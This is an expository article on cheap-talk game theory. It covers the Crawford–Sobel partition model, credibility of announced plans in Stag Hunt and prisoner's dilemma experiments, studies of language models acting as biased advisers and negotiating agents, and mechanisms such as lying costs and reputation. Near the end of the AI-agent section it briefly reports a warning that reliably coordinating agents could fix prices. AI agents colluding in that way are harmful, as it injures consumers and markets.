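# Cheap talk: when costless statements can be credible

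## How a biased adviser can still inform: the Crawford–Sobel model

Cheap talk is communication that costs nothing to send, commits nobody to anything and can't be checked by the listener. A job applicant's description of her talents is a typical case. Signed contracts and university degrees are not cheap talk, because a contract is binding and a degree takes years of work. Economists and political scientists study cheap talk with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Their basic question is why anyone should believe it when a lie costs no more than the truth.

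Talk is cheap in the sense that the words themselves don't change anyone's payoff, but the listener acts on them, and the action matters to both sides. If a misinformed listener's mistakes also hurt the speaker, even an unscrupulous speaker has a reason to tell the truth. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, an introduction to the subject for economists, call the view that nobody should believe cheap talk a verbal confusion.

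In their example, Sally applies for a job with an employer, Rayco. Sally is the sender, the informed party who speaks. Rayco is the receiver, which hears the message and chooses an action affecting both. Rayco can give Sally a demanding job, which needs high ability, or an undemanding one, which an able person would find dull and do badly. Sally knows her ability, but Rayco thinks high and low are equally likely. The table lists Sally's payoff and then Rayco's, with two versions of what a low-ability Sally might want.

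| Sally's ability | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| High | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Low, and she wants the job that suits her | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| Low, and she wants the demanding job anyway | 2, 0 | 1, 3 |

When Sally wants the job that suits her, she can state her ability and Rayco can believe her. This is an equilibrium because neither side gains by changing only its own strategy, and each side's beliefs fit the strategies. If Sally lied, she would end up in a job she dislikes. Farrell and Rabin call a message self-signaling when the speaker wants the listener to believe it if and only if it is true. This test is harder to apply when the message concerns the speaker's own plans. If Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability, perhaps because it pays better, "my ability is high" fails the test because she would say it either way. Rayco then learns nothing from the claim and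 relies on its prior odds, which favor the undemanding job (an expected payoff of 1.5 against 0.5).

That last outcome is a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Every cheap-talk game has one. If Rayco ignores what Sally says, she loses nothing by talking at random, and if she talks at random, Rayco is right to ignore her. This holds even when Sally wants the job that suits her, although babbling cuts her average payoff from 1.5 to 0.5 and Rayco's from 2 to 1.5. Farrell and Rabin find babbling absurd in that case, because people who share a language start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That judgment comes from outside the mathematics, where any two different words could stand for high and low ability.

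### The model

Most advisers fall somewhere between the two Sallys. They share some of the listener's interests but would still like to push the decision a little their own way. Thomas Schelling noted the contrast between shared and opposed interests in 1960. According to *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), from a graduate course at MIT, thinking about the cases in between led to the standard model, which Crawford and Sobel published in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982).

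Most later work uses a version of the model in which the state of the world is a number t, equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The sender sees t and sends a message. The receiver sees only the message and chooses an action a. The receiver loses (a − t)², and so wants the action to match the state. The sender loses (a − t − b)², and so wants an action higher than the state by a fixed amount b, the bias. Both know b. For example, t could be Sally's ability on a continuous scale, and a her pay and responsibilities. She would like Rayco to overrate her somewhat, but not so much that she ends up in a job she cannot handle.

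A biased sender will not be exactly honest with a receiver who believes every number it hears. If b = 0.05, a sender who sees 0.50 reports 0.55. If the receiver expects this and subtracts 0.05, the sender reports 0.60, and any larger discount leads to a larger exaggeration. Talk can still be informative when b is above zero because, as Farrell and Rabin explain, a meaningful message need not have a precise meaning. Suppose the receiver reacts to messages in only a few distinct ways. The sender can then no longer shade the truth by 0.05. The next higher claim may move the action so far past what the sender wants that it prefers the honest one.

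Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, the range from 0 to 1 divides into intervals and the sender reveals only which interval t lies in. This is called a partition equilibrium, and babbling is the case with a single interval. Part of the proof shows that an equilibrium can have only finitely many actions. If the sender can bring about two different actions, the sender is indifferent between them at some state in between. Both the receiver's ideal action at that state and the sender's, which is higher by b, must lie between the two actions. The actions must therefore be at least b apart, so only finitely many fit.

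The same indifference fixes the size of the intervals. Consider a sender whose state sits exactly on the boundary between two neighboring intervals. The receiver, knowing only the interval, picks its midpoint. The boundary sender wants an action b above the boundary, and is indifferent only if that point lies halfway between the two midpoints. In symbols, with boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to t_N = 1:

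t_j + b = ½ [ (t_{j−1} + t_j)/2 + (t_j + t_{j+1})/2 ]

which rearranges to

(t_{j+1} − t_j) = (t_j − t_{j−1}) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. If the lowest has length ℓ, N intervals have total length Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1.

With b = 0.05, three intervals satisfy the condition (0.6 is below 1) and four do not (1.2). The lowest interval has length 2/15, the next 1/3 and the highest 8/15, so the boundaries are 2/15 and 7/15. The receiver's three actions are 0.067, 0.30 and 0.733. Suppose a sender sees t = 0.40 and would like an action of 0.45. Truthfully reporting "middle" yields 0.30, which is 0.15 too low, while claiming "high" yields 0.733, which is 0.28 too high, so a self-interested sender tells the truth.

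The receiver's average loss in this equilibrium is 0.0159, against 0.0833 under babbling, so three vague messages remove about four fifths of the loss from ignorance. A low claim, which runs against the sender's bias, is the most precise. It narrows the state to a range of 0.133, while a high claim covers more than half the scale. The sender's temptation to exaggerate causes this vagueness, which hurts the sender too. With quadratic losses, the sender's average loss always equals the receiver's plus b², so here it is 0.0184. If the sender could be bound to exact honesty, that loss would fall to b² alone, or 0.0025.

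As the bias b grows, the maximum number of intervals falls, from seven at b = 0.01 to two at b = 0.12. Once b reaches 1/4, even two intervals fail the condition, and babbling is the only equilibrium left.

That cutoff applies when the state of the world has one dimension, and it does not hold for very biased speakers in general. Wolitzky gives an example, from work by Chakraborty and Harbaugh, of a seller who has two goods and wants only to sell one of them, no matter which. The buyer would learn nothing from the seller's claim that "both are excellent". But the seller has no reason to lie about which good is better, and in the example that comparison alone raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and leaves the buyer better off. Wolitzky doubts how robust such equilibria are, since a seller with even a slight private preference between the goods might name the preferred good instead of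 the better one.

### Which equilibrium?

The model does not determine how much the parties will communicate. At b = 0.05 there is an equilibrium with three intervals, another with two (divided at 0.4) and a third with one. Most applications assume the one with the most intervals. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under further assumptions, both sides prefer it before the sender learns the state. Once the sender learns the state, the two sides may no longer agree. A sender who sees t = 0.45 ideally wants an action of 0.50, which is exactly what the one-interval, or babbling, equilibrium produces.

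Chen, Kartik and Sobel later supplied a more formal argument, the "no incentive to separate" criterion, which rejects any equilibrium in which a sender at the very bottom of the scale would gain by proving it. At b = 0.05 that sender wants an action of 0.05. The three-interval equilibrium delivers 0.067, near enough, whereas the two-interval one delivers 0.20 and babbling 0.50, so only the first passes. (The original proof that an equilibrium exists for every number of intervals up to the maximum contained an error, which Kandori and Kono have since corrected.)

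Not everyone accepts that people will talk as informatively as their incentives permit. In Farrell and Rabin's counterexample, Sally knows which of two tasks is worth doing. If she keeps quiet, Rayco hires her as a manager to choose the task, and each side gets 3. If she tells, Rayco hires her for the right task at a lower salary, and she gets 2 while Rayco gets 5. There is an equilibrium in which she tells, but it requires Rayco to interpret everything she could say, even "I refuse to tell you", as naming one of the tasks, which is unreasonable. Farrell proposed a stricter test, under which certain unexpected but believable statements can upset an equilibrium, but it is no better as a general guide. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, a survey of the laboratory evidence, point out that it rejects every equilibrium of a Crawford–Sobel game in which talk can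 have any influence. Which equilibrium to expect is at least partly a question about how people behave.

### Experiments with people

Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji (1995), in *An experimental study of strategic information transmission*, ran the first direct test. They used four states and four actions, let senders name any run of consecutive states, and repeatedly rematched four senders with four receivers over twelve rounds. Messages became less informative as preferences diverged, as the model implies. Actions also matched states less often, but the difference was weak between neighboring levels of conflict and clear only between distant ones. The data fit exact equilibria less well. According to Blume and colleagues, several equilibria could account for the data at low conflict, but none could at higher conflict.

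In *Cheap Talk, Fraud, and Adverse Selection in Financial Markets*, Forsythe, Lundholm and Rietz (1999) studied a setting where talk should have been useless. A seller knew whether an asset was of low, medium or high quality, while a buyer knew only the odds and made a bid. Their interests conflicted so sharply that in equilibrium buyers disbelieve everything and trade collapses. When the experimenters let sellers talk, trade rose and the market became more efficient, but this happened because buyers believed exaggerated claims and often bid more than the asset was worth.

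The fullest numbers come from Cai and Wang's *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (2003; published in a journal in 2006). Their subjects, mostly UCLA undergraduates, played with states 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and actions from 1 to 9, and no two were paired more than once. The sender's ideal action exceeded the state by d, which took four values. Because the states are two units apart, full honesty is an equilibrium when d is at most 1, since even the smallest lie would push the action past the sender's ideal. At d = 4, the only equilibrium is babbling. The table compares the correlations in the most informative equilibrium with those observed.

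| Bias d | State and message: equilibrium | Observed | Message and action: equilibrium | Observed | State and action: equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

The observed figures in every column fall as bias rises, which is the central prediction. From d = 1.2 upward, however, senders reveal more than the most informative equilibrium allows, and receivers rely more on the messages. Economists call this overcommunication, and it did not disappear with practice within 31 rounds.

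It did not make receivers better off either. At d = 4 they averaged 65.8 points but would have averaged 71.6 if they had ignored every message, while senders gained about as much as receivers lost. The messages contained usable information, but too many receivers failed to correct for the exaggeration. When senders said "5", the true state averaged 3.25 and was 1 in 44 percent of cases, as one would expect if many senders were adding 4 to the truth.

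Cai and Wang explain the pattern by different depths of reasoning. The simplest sender tells the truth, and the simplest receiver believes it. A more sophisticated sender names the action he or she wants, and a more sophisticated receiver subtracts the bias. Higher levels continue in the same way. Cai and Wang could assign about three quarters of their subjects to one of these levels. A dislike of lying could also explain the pattern. Lafky, Lai and Lim (2022), in *Preferences vs. strategic thinking*, used an experiment with team decisions to distinguish the two explanations. They found that the vast majority of strategic truth-telling coincided with a best response to what senders believed, which favors the reasoning explanation.

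Laboratory experiments have hardly ever produced the partition itself. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* looks back over 25 years of these experiments and reports little or no support for it. Senders instead report the hidden number plus some amount, and a receiver who knows this can learn more from the message than any equilibrium would allow.

### Experiments with language models

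Language models do much the same thing, but more exactly. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) put eight models in the sender's role and logged 39,569 calls. Four were older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B) and four were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3). Each prompt gave the state, the bias and the sender's goal and asked for one short message. They scored the messages by the share of uncertainty about the state that they removed, from 0 for babbling to 1 for full revelation. The pooled figures exclude Llama, which broke the required format in 16 percent of its replies.

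| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Information in that equilibrium | Information in the models' messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The models mostly announced the state t plus their bias b. At b = 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of t + b. Anyone who knows b can subtract it, so the exaggeration gained the sender nothing. Telling the models to maximize their own payoff, or that honesty was important, made almost no difference.

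To test whether the models could play the equilibrium at all, Hasani Balyani and colleagues told the sender how many intervals the equilibrium has. With this hint, Gemini 3.5 Flash stated a correct interval in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, GPT-5.5 in 65 to 80 percent, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi-K3 in 20 to 64 percent. The four older models almost never did. The successful models may have calculated the intervals or recalled them, since the formula is standard and probably appears in training data. In a further test, the researchers gave a false hint, naming more intervals than the bias permits. Gemini 3.5 Flash still gave an interval from the true partition in 9 to 35 percent of messages, while the others did so in at most 2 percent.

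The original scoring program nearly reversed the hint results because it took the first number in each message and converted it to an action on a single scale. It counted "Interval 7" as 7 and "between 0.51 and 0.74" as 0.51. At b = 0.01, GPT-5.5 had given the exact boundaries of the seven-interval partition in 80 percent of its messages, but the program scored it as a two-interval sender with an information value of 0.17. When the researchers decoded each type of message separately, the value rose to 0.54, almost exactly the equilibrium figure. The percentages above come from a check they added, which reads the intervals directly from the text without statistical fitting.

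The unprompted results do not prove good character, because the "receiver" was a statistical procedure fitted to each model's own messages, so it estimated and removed whatever offset the model used. Vagueness does not help the sender against such a receiver. At b = 0.12, the sender's average loss is 0.0144 under full revelation and 0.0496 under the equilibrium partition. Following the hint raised the sender's loss in 29 of 32 combinations of model and bias. Hasani Balyani and colleagues accept that their experiment cannot show what the models would do if vagueness benefited the sender. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since.

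## When a statement about one's own plans is credible

Sally's ability is already fixed when she speaks, but someone who says "I'll be at the second restaurant" can still go elsewhere, and the listener's reaction may change where the speaker wants to go. So the listener must ask whether the speaker would want to carry out the plan once the listener believes it, as well as whether the message is self-signaling. Farrell and Rabin call a statement of intent self-committing if the listener's belief in it gives the speaker a reason to carry it out. Formally, the announced action and the listener's best reply to it must form an equilibrium of the game without talk.

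### Three games

Susan and Roberto want to eat together but are driving separately. Their town has three good restaurants and a poor one by the railway station. Each gets 3 if they meet at a good restaurant and 1 if they meet at the station. If they miss each other, anyone at a good restaurant gets 0 and anyone at the station gets −2. Susan says, "I'm off to Eatery 2", which is one of the good restaurants. Her statement passes both tests. If she thinks Roberto believes her, she expects to find him there and wants to go. If she were going elsewhere, she would not want him at Eatery 2. Talking also helps if the station is the town's usual meeting place. Without it, they may well both go there and get 1 each, when a single sentence would have got them 3 each.

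The other two games each offer a cooperative action. In the prisoner's dilemma it is high effort rather than low effort, and in the Stag Hunt it is hunting stag rather than rabbits. The table lists the speaker's payoff first, then the listener's.

| Who takes the cooperative action | Both | Only the speaker | Only the listener | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 7, 7 | 5, 8 | 8, 5 | 6, 6 |
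| Stag Hunt | 9, 9 | 0, 8 | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Susan's statement "I will put in high effort" fails both tests. It is not self-committing, because she earns more from low effort whatever Roberto does. It is not self-signaling, because she wants him to work hard whether or not she intends to do so herself. Even if Roberto believed her, he would still earn more from low effort.

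In the Stag Hunt, a message can be self-committing without being self-signaling. Artemis tells Calliope, "I will hunt stag." If Calliope believes this, she hunts stag too, and Artemis then gets 9 from keeping her word and 8 from breaking it, so the message is self-committing. But if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she gets 8 when Calliope hunts stag and only 7 when they both hunt rabbits. She would like Calliope to believe the message even when it is false, so it is not self-signaling.

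### Aumann's argument and the replies

In 1990 the game theorist Robert Aumann used this game to argue against the common assumption that people who can talk will agree on the better of two equilibria and then keep the agreement. He argued that, given the payoffs, each hunter wants the other to hunt stag, whatever he plans to do himself. If saying "I will hunt stag" makes that any more likely, a hunter will say it whether or not he means it. The listener therefore learns only what the speaker wants him to do, which he knew already. A sensible listener should act as if nobody had spoken, and an agreement between the two hunters gives them no more assurance than a single announcement.

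Without talk, hunting stag is risky. If the other hunter goes for the stag with probability p, hunting stag has an average payoff of 9p, and hunting rabbits has an average payoff of 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p. Stag is better only if 8p is greater than 7, so a hunter must be more than 7/8 sure that the other will hunt stag. Game theorists call the rabbit equilibrium risk-dominant, meaning roughly that it is the safer choice for someone unsure what the other will do. John Harsanyi had helped build a theory that favored the equilibrium with higher payoffs, but by 1995 Aumann's argument had convinced him to go by risk dominance alone (quoted in Charness, 2000, *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*).

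Farrell and Rabin found Aumann's argument forceful but suspected that talk would still do "a good deal" to bring the hunters to the stag. Farrell had argued in 1988 that it matters whether the speaker chooses her action or her message first. If Artemis has already decided to hunt rabbits, she will say "stag" anyway, as Aumann argued. If she speaks before deciding and expects Calliope to believe her, she does best to say "stag" and hunt it, which earns her 9, while hunting rabbits instead would earn her 8. A false announcement makes sense only if she has already ruled out the stag, most likely because she doubts that Calliope will trust her. Charness remarks that both views are internally consistent and that the outcome depends on what the players believe about each other.

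The same structure appears when one of two competing firms proposes, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine," with the threat of a return to full competition if either cheats. Farrell and Rabin point out that the proposal is self-committing if the firms care enough about future profits. It is usually not self-signaling, because a firm that plans to cheat also gains when its rival cuts output. By Aumann's reasoning, such talk would be harmless. Antitrust law treats it as harmful, and Farrell and Rabin think the experimental evidence generally supports the law.

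### Two tests that disagree

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested the argument on 160 people in Manchester. Each person played ten rounds, with a different partner each time. In the sessions with talk, both players completed the sentence "I intend to choose…" on a computer at the same time before choosing. One game lacked Aumann's feature because the safe action paid the same whatever the partner did. In the other game, a player who chose the safe action earned more if the partner took the risk.

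| | Without Aumann's feature | With Aumann's feature |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the risky action | 1000 each | 1000 each |
| Both play safe | 800 each | 700 each |
| One plays safe, the other takes the risk | 800 and 0 | 900 and 0 |
| Best outcome reached, no talk | 2% | 5.5% |
| Best outcome reached, with talk | 70% | 18.5% |
| Agreements on the risky action that both kept | 137 of 148 | 32 of 130 |
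| Mismatched choices, no talk | 30% | 27% |
| Mismatched choices, with talk | 13.5% | 47% |

Players announced the risky action about equally often in both games, more than 80 percent of the time, but those who announced it then chose it 87 percent of the time in the first game and 45 percent in the second. Talk increased mismatches in the second game because some players trusted an agreement that their partners broke. Given how others behaved, the most profitable strategy in that game was to announce the risky action and then play safe.

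Clark and colleagues also ran a third game in which players had a reason to be honest, because a player who chose the safe action wanted the partner to choose it too. Players mostly kept their agreements, but they used them to settle on the safe outcome, which paid 900, rather than the risky one, which paid 1000. Only about half of the announcements proposed the risky action. People may therefore fail to reach the best outcome even when their statements are credible.

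Charness's experiment with 252 people in Barcelona came out very differently. Only one player in each pair sent a message, by marking a form that read "I intend to play [A or B]", and partners changed at random each round. Charness used three versions of the Stag Hunt, all with Aumann's feature. Both players hunted stag in 86 percent of cases with messages and 16 percent without. When senders announced stag, senders and receivers each hunted it 94 percent of the time. The results barely changed across the three versions, although the probability a player had to assign to the other hunting stag, for hunting it to be worthwhile, ranged from 2/3 to 7/8.

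Charness also tested Farrell's point about timing. When senders had to commit to an action before writing their message, and everyone knew it, only 57 percent of those who announced stag had chosen it. (The article's text gives 52 percent overall, but its tables give 57.) The share of stag outcomes fell to 38 percent. Of the six groups in this condition, two almost always hunted stag, two quickly gave it up and two remained mixed. With so few groups, these results differed significantly from those with the message first on the most cautious statistical test, but not from those with no talk at all.

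A prisoner's dilemma tested whether people simply felt bound by what they had written. They did not, since senders announced cooperation 79 percent of the time but 90 percent of all choices were defections.

Payoffs do not explain the large difference between the Manchester and Barcelona results, because when Charness reran the Manchester game in Barcelona with one-way messages, pairs reached the best outcome 84 percent of the time. Two simultaneous announcements may be harder to interpret than one, but two-way talk is not worse in general. In an earlier experiment by Cooper and colleagues, on the game without Aumann's feature, two-way talk produced the best outcome 90 percent of the time, against 53 percent for one-way talk. A mark on paper may also feel more binding than a keystroke, although it did not bind anyone in the prisoner's dilemma.

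The most plausible explanation is that the two groups came to expect different levels of honesty. When a hunter must be 7/8 sure of the other, trusting announcements is a losing policy if more than one in eight is false. The Barcelona senders were honest often enough to meet that threshold, and the Manchester players fell far short of it. In both places experience confirmed the prevailing belief. *Communication and Efficiency in Coordination Game Experiments* (Burton, Loomes and Sefton, 2005) provides further evidence. Most players announced the risky action and chose it if their partner had announced it too, but a significant minority misstated their plans. In some sessions with such players, behavior settled into false announcements followed by safe choices.

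Aumann was wrong that an announcement carries no information. Even in the Manchester experiment, talk raised the share of risky choices from 19 to 42 percent in the game with the feature he described. But he was right about the kind of game in which trust breaks down easily.

### Promises against one's own interest

Talk sometimes helps even in the prisoner's dilemma, where it should be useless. In *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, Duffy and Feltovich (2000) had students in Pittsburgh play ten rounds with changing partners. Cooperation rose from 22 percent without messages to 40 percent when one player could announce a plan. The temptation to defect was weaker than in Charness's Barcelona experiment, which may explain part of the contrast. Defecting against a cooperator raised a player's payoff from 70 to 80 points, compared with 90 to 120 in Barcelona.

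Duffy and Feltovich also compared messages with information about past behavior by showing some players what their partner had done in the previous round. In the prisoner's dilemma, these players cooperated roughly 40 percent of the time, about the same as with messages. In a Stag Hunt without Aumann's feature, partners matched their choices 84 percent of the time with messages, 67 percent when they could see past behavior and 51 percent with neither.

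Farrell and Rabin suggest that for moderate stakes many people do not really face a prisoner's dilemma, because they get some satisfaction from mutual cooperation and so prefer to cooperate if the other person does. A promise to cooperate then becomes self-committing, as in the Stag Hunt. A dislike of lying could have a similar effect. Charness notes that, in one theoretical model, even slight discomfort at sending a false message is enough to lead Stag Hunt players to the better outcome. Clark and colleagues proposed testing whether people care about keeping their word by replacing "I intend to choose red" with "I want you to choose red". Aumann's reasoning applies equally to both sentences, but speakers can break their word only after saying the first.

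Experiments have tested why people keep promises. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg let one player decide whether to trust another, who could then act generously or selfishly. Messages from the second player, especially promises, led to more trust and more generosity. Charness and Dufwenberg attributed this to guilt, since people dislike disappointing expectations and a promise raises them. In 2008, Christoph Vanberg proposed instead that people prefer to keep their word whatever the other person expects. To separate the two motives, he switched some players' partners after the messages, so that a player could face someone who had received a promise from somebody else and expected just as much. People kept their own promises more often than they honored a stranger's, which counts against guilt as the whole explanation.

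Whether a promise deserves belief depends partly on why the speaker would keep it. A speaker moved only by guilt has little reason to keep a promise that she thinks nobody believed, while one who cares about keeping her word still has a reason.

### Talk between AI agents

The people in these experiments already shared a language. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) studied software agents that started without one. Two agents divided a pool of peppers, cherries and strawberries, and each knew only its own values for the items. They learned by trial and error, guided only by their rewards. They could make proposals, which became binding when the other agent accepted, and they could also send strings of symbols that had no fixed meaning and no binding force.

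When the researchers hid the proposals and left only these symbols, agents rewarded for their own share did not learn to use them. They mostly repeated a single symbol and obtained 75 percent of the best possible joint reward, compared with 77 percent with no communication. Agents rewarded for the pair's total reached 99 percent with the symbols and 95 percent without them. Cao and colleagues concluded that cooperation is needed for a language to emerge. They also suspected that selfish agents might do better if they met repeatedly and could punish a mismatch between words and deeds.

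Language models learn language from human text, so they can understand each other even when their goals are selfish. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) compared negotiating language-model agents with and without several rounds of talk. Under competitive conditions, talk raised joint efficiency from 18.0 to 63.2 percent. Much of the gain came from avoiding rounds in which the agents together claimed more than the available supply. This happened in about four rounds out of five without talk and in fewer than one in three with it. Overclaiming hurts all the agents, even when they are competing, so part of their problem resembled Susan and Roberto's.

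Lore and Heydari (2026), in *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, had pairs of agents play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. The agents didn't know how many rounds there would be. The study used four small open models (Qwen 2.5, Falcon 3, Granite 3.3 and Gemma 2, with 7 to 9 billion parameters) and six descriptions of the situation, such as a business deal or a team project. In half of the games, each agent sent the other a one-sentence message before every choice. In 20 of the 24 combinations of model and description, average cooperation varied less from round to round when the agents exchanged messages. The reduction was statistically significant in 17 of those 20.

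Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, extended the work to four games and 19,200 pairs, and measured how often each agent changed its action from one round to the next. With talk, this rate fell from 63.8 to 18.9 percent. Most of the drop came from two models, Qwen and Granite. Without messages, 91.5 percent of Qwen agents and 83.2 percent of Granite agents switched after every round, even in a game where one action was always better. Talk largely ended this alternation. In Gemma and Falcon, it reduced switching by only 14.5 and 8.3 percentage points.

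This measure of stability gives steady defection the same score as steady cooperation, and it does not record whether agents did what they had announced. In a separate count of cooperation, the share of rounds with mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 42 to 72 percent with talk, and the share in which both agents hunted stag in the Stag Hunt rose from 56 to 83 percent. The Stag Hunt gain again came from Qwen and Granite. Gemma and Falcon already hunted stag about nine times in ten, and talk hardly changed that. The game was also not a hard test of Aumann's argument. It has the feature his argument relies on, but its payoffs favor hunting stag whenever the partner is more than 1/3 likely to do the same. The agents also met the same partner for ten rounds, so they could punish a partner who did not do what it had announced.

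Trust does not explain all of the steadying effect. Lorè and colleagues replayed recorded games and replaced the partner's message with four irrelevant sentences, including "The sky is blue." This filler steadied Falcon's next choices about as much as the real message did, and Qwen's a little more than half as much. But when the filler was presented as a message from the partner, all four models became less steady, so content and apparent source also mattered.

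Lore and Heydari argue that stability is worth having even when agents settle on a poor outcome, because people can correct a predictable system more easily than an erratic one. They also warn that the ability to coordinate reliably could help agents fix prices.

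## What makes words more credible: lying costs, reputation, more advisers, proof and bets

People are more likely to be honest when they dislike breaking promises or expect to meet again, because lying then has a downside for them. Other arrangements also give lying a downside, or give the listener better evidence than the speaker's words.

A seller's product is good with probability 0.3. The buyer gains 10 from a good product and loses 10 from a bad one, so she buys only if she believes the product is good with probability at least 0.5. A sale is worth 10 to the seller whether the product is good or bad. The seller knows which it is, but would say "it's good" in both cases. Under cheap talk, the buyer's estimate therefore stays at 0.3 and she doesn't buy. Each row of the table changes one condition.

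| Condition | Chance of a sale | Good seller gets | Bad seller gets | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap talk | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A lie costs 8 on average | 48% | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| A lie costs more than 10 on average | 30% | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Good sellers can prove quality | 30% | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| A warranty costs good sellers 2, bad ones 12 | 30% | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| The seller commits to a test in advance | 60% | 10 | 4.3 | 0 |

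### Lying costs

Suppose false claims are sometimes discovered and lead to a fine or a lawsuit. A bad seller gains 10 from a sale if he lies. If one lie in four is discovered, a loss above 40 deters him, because his expected loss is more than 10. Only good sellers then claim to be good, so the buyer can believe them.

A smaller penalty deters only some lies. Suppose the penalty averages 8 per lie, whether or not the buyer believes it. If no bad seller lied, the buyer would trust every claim and a lie would earn 2. If all of them lied, she would never buy and a lie would lose 8. In equilibrium 3/7 of bad sellers lie, which makes exactly half of all claims true. The buyer is then indifferent and buys 80 percent of the time, so a lie just breaks even. Good sellers now make most of their sales, but the buyer's losses on bad purchases cancel her gains on good ones. She benefits only when the expected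 penalty exceeds 10.

When quality varies along a continuous scale, lying costs produce exaggeration. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds to the Crawford–Sobel model a cost that rises ever more steeply as a claim moves away from the truth. Almost every sender overstates his quality, but the receiver is right on average because she expects this and adjusts. A sender who told the plain truth would therefore seem worse than he is, so he has to exaggerate, and bear the cost of doing so, to be judged accurately. Senders low on the scale still reveal their exact quality, while those near the top have no higher claims left to make and cluster on the highest ones. Claims approach the plain truth as the cost of lying rises, and become more inflated and less informative as it falls.

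Kartik gives the example of stock analysts whose firms also do business with the companies the analysts review. These analysts tend to inflate their recommendations, and the model implies that they will inflate them less if their pay and future reputation depend more on accuracy.

Conscience can also deter people from lying. In *Deception: The Role of Consequences* (2005), Uri Gneezy had one player tell another which of two options would pay the second player more. Only the first player knew the amounts. When a lie could earn the sender $1 and cost the receiver $1, 36 percent of senders lied. The share fell to 17 percent when the receiver stood to lose $10, and rose to 52 percent when the sender also stood to gain $10. Gneezy then had other people choose between the same pairs of payments without any message. In the same three cases, 66, 42 and 90 percent took the option that favored themselves,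 which means many people who would take the money would not lie to get it.

Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik later noticed that these figures fit a population in which some people never lie and the rest lie whenever they prefer the result. In each version, the share who lied was roughly half the share who took the money when no lie was needed.

Johannes Abeler, Daniele Nosenzo and Collin Raymond pooled 90 studies with more than 44,000 participants in *Preferences for Truth-Telling* (2019). Participants typically rolled a die in private, so nobody could catch an individual liar, and received more money for reporting a higher number. On average they gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and higher stakes made little difference. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond favor an explanation that combines a wish to be honest with a wish to look honest.

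Sellers' reluctance to lie would still not be enough to persuade the buyer. If 52 percent of bad sellers lied, the rate in Gneezy's high-stakes version, a claim of quality would be true 45 percent of the time. That is well above 30 percent but below the 50 percent the buyer requires. Professional sellers may also be less reluctant to lie than participants in experiments, who were playing for modest sums.

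### Reputation

The prospect of repeat business can deter a seller who has no qualms about lying. A seller whom buyers trust earns an average of 3 per product, since three products in ten are good. If buyers discover every lie and never trust a liar again, having four more products to sell is enough to deter him, because lying would cost him 12 in later sales. If half of all lies go unnoticed, it takes seven more products to deter him.

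This deterrent fails on the last product, and on any product worth far more than those that follow it. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) studies a listener who does not know whether the speaker is a friend or an enemy. An enemy may give accurate information for a long time so that the listener will believe a later lie about something important.

Suppose that 60 percent of sellers never lie, and that each seller offers one product whose sale is worth 10 to him and later another worth 100. A dishonest seller whose first product is bad admits it and gives up the 10, because being caught in a lie would cost him the chance of 100. Since every seller is honest about the first product, the buyer gets accurate information about it, but a seller's record doesn't help her predict whether he will be honest about the second. All the dishonest sellers then call the second product good. She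 buys because 52 percent of the claims that it is good are still true, and the sellers who lied get their 100.

### Proof, warranties and tests

Under verifiable disclosure, the seller may withhold evidence but cannot fake it. A good seller shows a laboratory report, and the buyer infers from silence that the product is bad. With many grades of quality, the best seller shows proof, which lowers the average quality of those who stay silent, so the next best shows proof too, and so on down to the worst. Economists call this unraveling. Kartik's model connects unraveling to cheap talk. If senders can also stay silent or speak vaguely at no cost, and the conflict of interest is large, raising the lying cost moves the outcome from babbling toward full revelation.

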